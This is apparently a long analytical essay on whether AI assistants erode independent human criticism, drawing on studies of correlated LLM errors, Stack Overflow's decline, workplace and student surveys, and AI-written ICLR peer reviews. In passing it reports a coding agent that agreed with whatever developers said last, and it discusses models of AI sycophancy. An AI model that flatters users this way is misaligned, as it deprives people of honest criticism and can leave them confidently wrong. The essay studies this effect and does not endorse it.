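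Putting the same question to several AI assistants instead of one may provide less variety than a user expects. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had average similarities of 71% to 82%. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, "time is a river" dominated. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

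These scores don't measure r, and they are easy to overinterpret. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 70% to 72% even when they express quite different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. But Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and people might also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

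In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their average error correlation was 0.39. The nine were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

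Kohli estimated that ten people doing such tasks would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between human and AI crowds, but it somewhat favors the humans because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small, weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the majority vote of the original three models was slightly more accurate than that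 of the mixed panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%).

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, the chance that both do is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

They found that pairing models from different families lowered the average r from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this would reduce the share that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving r at 0.36 would reduce that share to 4.2%. In their data, switching to a different family made little difference to shared errors, and on a second measure shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them.

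Asking several current assistants therefore provides only a small part of the benefit of consulting a crowd. It probably helps most against the quirks of a single product and least against misconceptions common in the text they were all trained on.

### What counting votes leaves out

An average correlation can hide cases in which every adviser fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems. This was more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs, although it rests on only 17 problems. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced a correct answer to those problems.

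However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Neither the formula nor a majority vote accounts for persuasion, but in several of Trouche and colleagues' groups, a lone member with a good argument won over the rest. A user who can recognize the better argument could likewise side with the one assistant that disagrees with the others. This is hard to automate, as Chen found when testing four programs that chose which model to trust on each question. They achieved almost none of the possible benefit. Users therefore need good judgment already if they are to benefit from consulting several assistants.

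The models of sycophancy have a different gap, which matters more for the claim about judgment. They assume that users reason perfectly in every round, so users can acquire a false belief but can't get worse at thinking or learn from having been fooled. The models therefore explain how a person could become confidently wrong on one question without being careless, but they don't address whether months of agreeable answers would leave that person worse at judging the next one.

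## What the records of online communities show

Agreeable answers from AI assistants can displace human argument only if people have stopped asking each other questions. Stack Overflow is the best place to check this because anyone can count its posts with the public Stack Exchange Data Explorer.

### From 207,204 questions a month to 1,442

Programmers asked 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). That is a fall of 99.3%.

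| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it caused almost none of the 39% fall in questions between 2016 and 2022. After that, questions fell much faster. If they had kept declining at their 2020–2022 rate of about 15% a year, programmers would have asked roughly 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

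Published figures for the same month often conflict, mainly because users and moderators keep deleting questions. The usual query counts only questions that still exist, so the total for any month shrinks over time. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 the Data Explorer's count for that month had fallen to 3,314. The count for July 2026 has also fallen, to 1,346 in *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*.

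Some reports put December 2025 at 6,866 questions, which probably includes deleted ones. jpluimers (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* that a widely shared chart from Sherwood News also includes deleted questions, and that a slightly different query reproduces it. If both the 6,866 figure and the count without deleted questions are right, more than half of that month's questions have since been deleted.

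The lowest figure in circulation for Stack Overflow's monthly questions, "about 300", comes from Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026), published on 5 January, only days into the month. The total for the full month was 2,910 questions.

### Comparing Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT threatened less

To find out how much of the early decline was due to ChatGPT, we need an estimate of what would have happened without it. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) bases its estimate on four similar sites. Two were programming sites for users in countries where OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT: the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free ChatGPT of the time was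 poor at mathematics.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It takes the change at the affected site and removes the change at the comparison sites over the same weeks. For example, if Stack Overflow lost a third of its posts while the comparison sites lost a ninth, it would keep 2/3 of its posts and they would keep 8/9 of theirs. Dividing 2/3 by 8/9 gives 0.75, a relative fall of 25%.

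The researchers applied this to weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023 with a regression:

log(posts) = site's usual level + effect of that week on all sites + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0)

After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had an estimated 15% fewer posts on average than the comparison predicted (β = −0.163, and e^−0.163 ≈ 0.85). The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, though chance could still explain that fall. Answers must therefore have fallen by more than questions did.

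This assumes that without ChatGPT, posts on Stack Overflow would have followed the same trend as posts on the other sites. Posting on all five sites had followed similar trends during 2022, and the result held when the researchers gave each site its own trend or started the data in 2019. It also didn't depend on the Russian and Chinese sites, which matters because Russia invaded Ukraine during the period studied.

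A second assumption is that nothing else affected Stack Overflow alone during those months. The moderators' strike of 2023, the most obvious candidate, began in June, just after the data end.

Some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT through software that disguises their location. That would have reduced posts on the comparison sites too and made the estimate too small, so del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues call 25% a lower bound, though this is true only if the other assumptions hold.

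The comparison also can't be used to estimate the much larger losses that came later. By 2024, capable models were available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what would happen without AI assistants. For this reason, the researchers decided not to extend their estimate.

### Why Reddit held up

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a similar conclusion about Stack Overflow using a different method. They predicted its daily visits from the traffic of other popular websites and found that actual visits were about 12% lower, a shortfall of roughly a million people a day. They also found a marked decline in questions on the 50 most popular topics compared with the same months a year earlier.

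They also ran the second comparison on Reddit's developer communities and, as mentioned earlier, found no decline, which they attribute to the communities' social fabric. But their data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

A more recent study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), compared 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities devoted to things like knitting and houseplants. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The true change could have been zero, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

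They then reran the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect, and often found large apparent effects anyway. Communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, are the clearest case. Their posts had been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years before the release, so the 18.3% drop after it isn't good evidence of displacement.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this kind could explain the declines other researchers have reported, including the one on Stack Overflow, because a comparison with other websites can't account for problems specific to one site. This is a reasonable objection to an estimate of 10% or 15%, but drift is a much less plausible explanation for a site that went from 1.3 million questions a year to about 109,000 in three years.

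By 2024–25, when far more people used AI, posts in the advice communities had risen by 24% relative to posts in the hobby communities. By then, Reddit had signed a licensing deal with Google, and Google had started putting AI summaries above its search results, so the rise may have little to do with how people feel about asking strangers for advice. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with a large hidden loss.

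AI might have written some of the posts. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts and estimated that the AI-written share had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no such rise among comments, although the software often missed comments written by newer models.

So Reddit as a whole has not declined the way Stack Overflow has. It is less certain that Reddit's developer communities have avoided a decline since early 2023, because Ibrahim and Zaki studied advice communities in general.

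Ibrahim and Zaki's results also make the social-fabric explanation look incomplete. People go to r/legaladvice mainly for information, which an assistant can supply, but the advice communities did not shrink. They couldn't test directly whether sociable communities fared better, because communities for emotional support and communities for information were already growing at different rates before ChatGPT.

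### Harder questions, but fewer of them

The questions Stack Overflow has lost could be mostly routine ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions from November 2020 to November 2025. Basic questions made up 33.5% of the total on average before ChatGPT and about 6.7% three years after its release. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

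These percentages come from a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, which an AI model sorted by difficulty. To check the model, the researchers had four people grade 324 questions, but all four agreed on only 124, so the line between basic and advanced is unclear. A more mechanical measure, the number of branches and loops in posted code, rose only about 5% relative to its earlier trend across 13 languages. The questions have probably become harder, but perhaps not by as much as the model's labels suggest.

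Although the share of advanced questions rose 3.6-fold, their number appears to have fallen, because the total number of questions fell by much more than the 72% that would have offset the rise. This estimate is rough because it applies the percentages for Python questions to the whole site.

| Questions | Average month in 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111,400 | 3,314 | −97% |
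| Basic | 37,300 | 220 | −99% |
| Advanced | 16,700 | 1,780 | −89% |

Han and colleagues estimate a smaller overall decline, with questions in 30 languages about 80% below their earlier trend. Even by that estimate, advanced questions would be about 28% below trend. People have therefore stopped asking many of their hard questions on the site, as well as their easy ones.

The loss of basic questions may matter too. The shop programmer's request for a faster refresh would probably be labeled basic, yet it rested on a mistake that strangers could have pointed out. Difficulty labels measure how hard a question is to answer, not whether the asker has misunderstood the problem.

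The people who supply the criticism have also changed their habits. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied members who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the year after the release, those who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers. They asked about as many questions as before, but more of them were about new and fast-growing topics.

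Members who had mainly asked questions began asking less and answering more. Askers became less likely to accept their answers, which came to resemble ChatGPT's more closely. The resemblance doesn't prove that any particular answer came from ChatGPT, but a forum where novices pass on an assistant's answers and experts stop posting would offer less independent criticism than its post count suggests.

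Researchers disagree about who left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell least, by about 8%, compared with 15% for members with more than 100 earlier posts and about 22% for those in between. Burtch and colleagues found that newer accounts were the most likely to leave. The remaining members lost critics if experts left first, but if newcomers did, fewer people were learning to criticize.

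### Other reasons to leave

Stack Overflow had stopped growing long before people could ask a chatbot instead. When the site was receiving about 8,000 questions a day, Ericson (2016) discussed a suggestion that the number of people willing to answer naturally limits the number of questions. He didn't find this explanation fully satisfying, though he noted that a small group of moderators had already dealt with 3.3 million flagged posts.

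Slashdot traces Stack Overflow's decline to 2014, when the site made moderation more efficient and began closing more questions. Research cited by PPC Land found that 49% of 968 sampled posts by new users were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Established members could have their questions closed too. In *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, Hopeseekr, whose reputation score ranked in the top 1% of contributors, describes asking one question in 2024, seeing it closed almost immediately and giving up on the site.

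Another possibility is that the site had already answered most of the common questions. jpluimers notes that few new programming languages have become popular in the past decade and that some discussion has moved to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. If most common questions had been answered, new questions on well-covered topics should have dwindled even without AI. Han and colleagues found that popular Python topics lost share after ChatGPT's release, but they found no similar shift when they ran the same analysis on 2019–2022, which counts against saturation as the main cause.

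The strike came in the summer of 2023, after the company changed its policy on AI-generated posts. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, place the strike in a longer history of conflict between online communities and the companies that host them. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, treats the strike and the new policies as further breaks in the data and concludes that we can't attribute the whole decline since 2022 to AI. Pang and colleagues report that the company also laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023.

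The older causes explain why the site was losing questions in 2022 better than they explain why the losses suddenly sped up. Moderation had been strict for years, but the site still received more than 1.3 million questions that year. The timing, the comparison with similar sites and the larger losses in languages with plenty of training data point to AI as the main cause of the acceleration.

Still, assigning each cause a fixed percentage makes little sense. Strict moderation may have left many people ready to leave once they had an alternative, and assistants, which don't close questions as duplicates, then gave them one. Each departure also makes the site less useful to others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that experts answer less when fewer people will see their answers, and an asker who gets no answer has less reason to return. The first departures to AI could therefore have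 caused later ones among people who didn't use it much.

### What a count of posts leaves out

None of these figures measures how much disagreement disappeared, but the number of answers per question gives some indication. Competing answers had already become less common before ChatGPT. According to jpluimers, questions received more than one answer each on average until about 2018 and fewer than one from 2020. Answers then fell faster than questions, so competing answers have probably become rarer still, although we can't tell from an average how many questions still attract several replies.

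Votes are the closest measure of disagreement in the records. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in upvotes or downvotes per post in the first six months, and the share of questions with negative scores stayed flat. This suggests that readers were as critical of the remaining posts as before, though total votes fell roughly in line with the number of posts. A commenter on Stack Overflow's blog claimed in 2023 that votes and accepted answers had dropped by 60–80% since May 2020. That would put much of the loss before ChatGPT, but the comment is weak evidence on its own.

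Criticism is easier to trace on GitHub because programmers publicly review each other's code. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025. Before AI tools became common, developers who produced more than usual in a quarter also tended to review, comment and mention other people more. After mid-2022 this link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 developers who answered a survey, the change followed the date each said they had started using AI, and it was larger for heavier users.

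The link could have weakened because people consulted others less, or because they wrote more code with AI while consulting others as much as before. Jiang's result therefore suggests that developers can now produce more work without a matching increase in public scrutiny, but it doesn't establish that the amount of criticism fell. The link weakened most for requests for information, troubleshooting and early evaluation of ideas, which are easy to take to an assistant, and less for exchanges that depend on context or on meeting new people.

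Two findings about Wikipedia similarly leave out the discussion pages where editors argue over articles. Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite research in which views and edits fell more for articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of automated programs that collect its text. Fewer readers might eventually mean fewer editors, and so fewer of the politically mixed teams that Shi and colleagues studied, but committed editors can keep arguing as much as before even if many readers leave.

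Public records also omit criticism exchanged in private. Engineers and students say they now ask colleagues and classmates less often, and forums never recorded those conversations. Some former Stack Overflow users may also have moved their arguments to private chat groups, where researchers can't count them.

These studies' closest measure of judgment is whether an asker accepts someone's answer. After ChatGPT's release, former askers' answers were accepted less often, but many of these people were answering for the first time, perhaps with text copied from an assistant. To learn whether their own judgment had changed, researchers would need to test the same people without an assistant before and after they left the forum.

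## What engineers and students say about whom they now ask

To find out whether criticism between colleagues or classmates is becoming rarer, researchers have mostly had to rely on people's own accounts of whom they turn to now and whom they used to turn to.

### The first stop for questions

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). A common theme was that employees now went to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. One estimated that they took "80-90%" of their questions to Claude. Another said they depended on their team 80% less but still talked to people about the remaining 20%, which they considered crucial.

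The first employee also mentioned asking far more questions than before, so we can't tell from the percentage alone how many questions their colleagues lost. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If they now ask 30 in total and 80–90% go to Claude, colleagues get three to six. If they now ask 60, colleagues get six to twelve, which may be as many as before.

About half of the staff said they collaborated with their teams as before. Others worked more with Claude than with any colleague. Some of them were glad not to take up other people's time, while others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff brought fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

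These findings come only from the interviews, since none of the 24 questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is about whom employees consult. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who may have had stronger opinions about Claude than their colleagues, and the responses weren't anonymous. Employees might exaggerate how much they use their employer's product, but they have less reason to invent regrets about it. Their accounts of lost contact are therefore probably sincere, although we can't tell how common the experience is.

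### The paradox of supervision

Some engineers feared that they were losing their skills as they handed more work to Claude. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision," in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade from relying on it too much. One engineer worried more about this problem than about being unable to code alone.

Another engineer explained how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, and learns how the whole system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer misses this learning. To show why this matters, a security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer, and said only someone with experience would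 have recognized the danger.

Other staff were less concerned. One admitted that their skills were fading but said they could get them back if needed. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts. A third objected that the fear of "getting rusty" assumes programmers will go back to coding without AI. Several compared the change to earlier ones, when new programming languages took over details such as managing the computer's memory. Most programmers now work without understanding those details well.

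These replies are more convincing about writing code than about checking it. Programmers could safely forget how to manage memory because the software that took it over is very reliable. Claude's work still needed checking, and more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to it. If later models are reliable enough to need little checking, the old skills will matter less. Until then, an engineer who plans to relearn a skill when it is needed may find it hard to recognize that need without the skill.

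Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills, so the paradox is plausible but unmeasured. Some engineers try to keep their skills by occasionally solving a problem without Claude. The paradox is also separate from the loss of critics. An engineer could fall out of practice even if colleagues review all their code, or could write all of it themselves and never hear an objection.

### When a friend passes on ChatGPT's answer

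For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help between students now often passed through AI. One of them had never used generative AI herself, but when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. "Even if I don't use it, I definitely still indirectly use it," she said. Another student would put a classmate's question to ChatGPT, send back the reply and get warm thanks, although she felt she had done nothing.

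Four students described less discussion or less variety in their communities. One compared programming styles to handwriting and said that AI "will only give you Times New Roman". He still asked his friends for their solutions because each of them wrote code differently.

A community can therefore keep all its members and still lose most of its independent views. Suppose a student asks five classmates, and each has an even chance of passing on the assistant's answer instead of working one out. Any two of them will both pass it on a quarter of the time. If the assistant is about as accurate as a classmate, and the classmates' own errors would have been unrelated, the correlation between their errors is 0.25. By the formula for dependent advisers given earlier, the five are worth

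5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5

independent ones. If each has a 90% chance of passing on the assistant's answer, the correlation rises to 0.81 and the five are worth only 1.2. However accurate the assistant is, several friends will seem to confirm any mistake it makes, and the student may not know that they all got it from the same place.

Friends who check the assistant's answer before passing it on still contribute their own judgment. *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026) reports interviews with 13 software professionals at four Brazilian companies. An intern said he now asked AI for advice instead of his colleagues. On another team, someone in a group discussion would ask ChatGPT for suggestions, and everyone could then discuss the reply. A project manager described reviewing AI suggestions and removing the ones that made no sense. A group that reads the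 AI's answer together can still criticize it, though seeing it first may steer the discussion.

Some of the students' communities had also become less active. One student said her classes still set up groups on Discord, a chat platform, but hardly anyone posted because ChatGPT answered most questions. Another had stopped browsing her classmates' questions. She may have lost a way to learn even if she had rarely posted, because people can learn from an argument without joining in.

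Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal, and because the participants were volunteers, the study can't show how common such changes are. In a larger survey at several institutions, *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), students ranked AI behind online search and friends as a source of help, and high school students ranked friends and classmates first. A comparison with a 2023–24 survey of European university students suggested that AI's rise as a source of help had leveled off. But these rankings can't show whether the friends were passing on ChatGPT's answers.

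Computer science instructors in *To Police or to Guide* (2026) also reported that fewer students came to them for help and that students interacted less with each other. Some students seemed to stay away because they were ashamed of having used AI and feared being found out. If so, AI can cut students off from criticism even when it hasn't answered their questions, because students who submit code they can't explain have a reason to avoid the instructor who would ask about it.

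### What larger surveys found

MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, ran the largest recent survey of whom workers consult. It questioned more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July 2026, according to FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. Among regular AI users, 74% said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. The survey also found that 59% of workers asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI.

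Other surveys give much lower figures, partly because they asked different questions:

- The software company Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in four countries, and 32% said they spoke to colleagues less since using generative AI, according to Print in the Channel's *1 in 3 Workers refer to AI more than their Colleagues*.
- CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 23% of workers who use AI, and 34% of those who use it daily, had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. The most common reason was to encourage the colleague to be self-sufficient.
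- In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of employed adults said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

The 74% and 32% figures could both be right, because someone can ask a chatbot one question that a colleague would have answered and still talk to colleagues as much as ever. Epoch AI has the most trustworthy sample of these surveys, 1,106 people from a panel recruited at random from US addresses, but it asked about handing over work rather than seeking advice. MyIQ's questions are the most relevant, but the company sells cognitive training and so has an interest in the idea that AI weakens thinking. MyIQ acknowledges that its findings don't establish that AI use weakens relationships at work.

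None of these surveys measured judgment. In MyIQ's survey, 62% of employees said using AI had made them more confident in making decisions independently. CNBC and SurveyMonkey found that 56% of AI users felt more confident in their skills and 45% thought AI had improved their critical thinking. Unless these people are also right more often, their confidence now matches their accuracy less well, and with fewer second opinions they are less likely to find out.

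People who ask AI before a colleague may still think the problem through themselves first. In the CNBC survey, 58% of AI users said they first tried to work out a new task on their own, while only 6% said they turned to AI first.

### Lost help and lost criticism

Most of these accounts describe people asking AI for help rather than criticism. When a junior engineer asks Claude what a setting does, a colleague avoids an interruption and nobody misses out on having their opinions challenged. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a senior engineer said AI now answered many of the questions that senior staff used to answer. A junior engineer recalled that a mentor had told them, when the mentorship ended, to take further questions to ChatGPT.

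Yet people who ask only for help often get criticism too, as the programmer with the overselling shop did, and a colleague can't object to a question they never hear. Most workers don't seem to be avoiding criticism on purpose. Newser reports that when Microsoft asked workers why they used AI instead of a colleague, 42% mentioned that it was available around the clock, and only 17% said they liked that it didn't judge them. People may therefore be losing much of this criticism because AI is convenient.

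A few studies covered criticism more directly. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers, including some students and teachers, to rate 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

| Activity | Average without AI | Average with AI | People who rated it lower with AI |
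|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 | 34 |
| Talking through technical problems with peers | 4.00 | 3.06 | 26 |
| Reviewing other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 | 18 |
| Receiving feedback on code from teachers or supervisors | 3.21 | 2.77 | 13 |

Ratings in the last two rows, which are about criticism, fell less than those in the first two. Most people gave the same rating for reviewing and for feedback with AI as without it, but nobody said they reviewed more code with AI. Ratings for feedback fell more among programmers with less than five years' experience (by 0.79 points, compared with 0.29 for the others). The less experienced group had only 14 people, so this difference could easily be due to chance, but it deserves a larger study because beginners have the most to learn from criticism.

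The ratings also depend on memory. Participants saw the two conditions side by side and may have idealized how they used to work. Still, the drop in reviewing is consistent with Jiang's GitHub records, in which the correlation between producing code and reviewing other people's code weakened.

Developers don't necessarily prefer AI's feedback to their teammates'. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days. The typical developer agreed that they turned to AI for feedback sooner than to teammates, but disagreed that its feedback was more helpful. In questionnaires at the end of each workday, the typical answer about helpfulness was neutral. People may therefore give up better criticism from teammates because AI feedback is easier to get.

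*When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against displacement. Among 152 software professionals, those who were more discerning about which tasks to give AI and where their own knowledge was better consulted teammates more. The link was weak, explaining about 6% of the variation in how much people consulted each other. Teams that already communicate well may also be better at using AI. The study compared people at a single point in time, so all of them could be consulting teammates less than before, even if the more discerning ones still do so most. A minority of participants did report consulting teammates less, including one who wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate".

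The conversations developers still have with colleagues may contain more disagreement than the ones AI has replaced. RDEL's *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, a newsletter's summary of research on developers, reports that routine questions moved to AI while the remaining conversations shifted toward reasoning together and weighing alternatives. Developers still wanted colleagues partly because AI tended to give them one combined answer instead of several perspectives. If this pattern is widespread, teams could talk less and lose little criticism, though they would still miss objections to questions that had seemed too routine to discuss.

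Whether an assistant makes up for those objections depends on how it behaves. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a coding agent immediately agreed with whatever developers had said last, whereas human pair programmers spend much of their time discussing the code. One participant who invited the agent to challenge their opinions learned new things about their own codebase.

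## Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Scientific reviewers write down their objections, whereas colleagues rarely keep a record of theirs. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, some of which post the reviews online. Authors still submit their work to other people, but some of those people may now pass on an AI's criticism, much as the students' friends passed on ChatGPT's answers.

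Three or four researchers typically review each paper, working separately at first. Each lists the paper's strengths and weaknesses, asks questions and gives a score. The authors reply, and the reviewers read each other's comments and may change their scores. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends whether to accept the paper. Chairs consider the reviewers' reasons as well as their scores, so one reviewer who has found an error in a proof can outweigh three who liked the paper.

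### One review in five

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. In November 2025, authors were complaining that AI had written some of the reviews for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector run on all 75,800 reviews classed 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use, even if only light editing. Pangram also estimated that AI had written more than half the text of 9% of the submitted papers, so the reviewers of those papers were overseeing AI output too.

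The detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI. When Emi tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled none of them fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited. But that test couldn't show how it classifies human reviews polished by AI. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, so some of the 21% may contain a reviewer's own points in an AI's words.

Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, and his post urges conferences to adopt AI detection, so the company benefits from a high figure. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked the labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a particular reviewer of using AI. Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Pangram had put its labels online and some authors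 may have looked up the labels on the reviews they received before complaining.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) ran two other detectors on the ICLR 2026 reviews, and one flagged 44.6% while the other flagged 16.5%. The stricter detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an AI had only polished. A fifth is therefore a reasonable guess at the share of reviews that AI wrote, but nobody knows how often it also supplied the criticism.

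ICLR responded that it would use detectors only to flag suspicious reviews for area chairs to examine. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. These measures would do little about a review that was accurate but made the same points as everyone else's.

### Three reviewers with one objection

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to train language models, but its authors tested the method only on small models, never compared it with the best existing one, and relied on a false assumption in a proof. If each of three reviewers finds a different flaw, the chair learns about all three. If all the reviewers object only to the small models, the authors can answer with one extra experiment, and the chair may accept the paper with a broken proof.

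When several reviewers raise the same objection, the repetition is useful if they thought of it separately. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of raising an objection if it is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the chair starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If one reviewer raises it, the odds are 3 to 1 that it is sound (75%). If three raise it independently, the odds are 27 to 1 (96%).

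But if all three reviewers took the objection from the same AI, and the AI is as reliable as one reviewer, the odds are still 3 to 1. Under the formula for correlated advisers, the three count as one. A chair who doesn't know where the objection came from will be 96% sure it is right when they should be only 75% sure, and won't have heard about the other two flaws.

### Similar reviews and repeated problems

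Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI makes reviews more alike. As in the *Artificial Hivemind* study, they used software to score the similarity of pairs of reviews, with a maximum score of 1.

Among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The gap was about half as large among reviews of similar length. This suggests that AI reviews are somewhat generic, but it can't show whether two AI reviews of the same paper raise the same problems.

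Researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for its conference reviews. The gap was much wider in the sections listing weaknesses and questions (0.835 against 0.658). Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas no stock phrase appeared in even 1% of a sample of real reviews.

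However, both models had the same instructions and filled in the same template, which must explain some of the similarity. Real reviewers write their own prompts and can edit the result. Schaeffer and colleagues also found, with other AI answers, that two texts can score high on this kind of measure while making different points.

Gusev dealt with this by counting the problems themselves. An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, read each review and listed every separate problem, meaning one that the authors could answer with a single fix or reply. Luna then compared the lists for each paper and grouped the entries that described the same problem. "Models are evaluated only up to 3B parameters" and "The benefit on larger models is untested" count as one problem, but complaints about two different missing comparisons count as two. The overlap between two reviews is

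overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

so a review with seven problems and one with eight have an overlap of 1/7, or 14%, if they share one.

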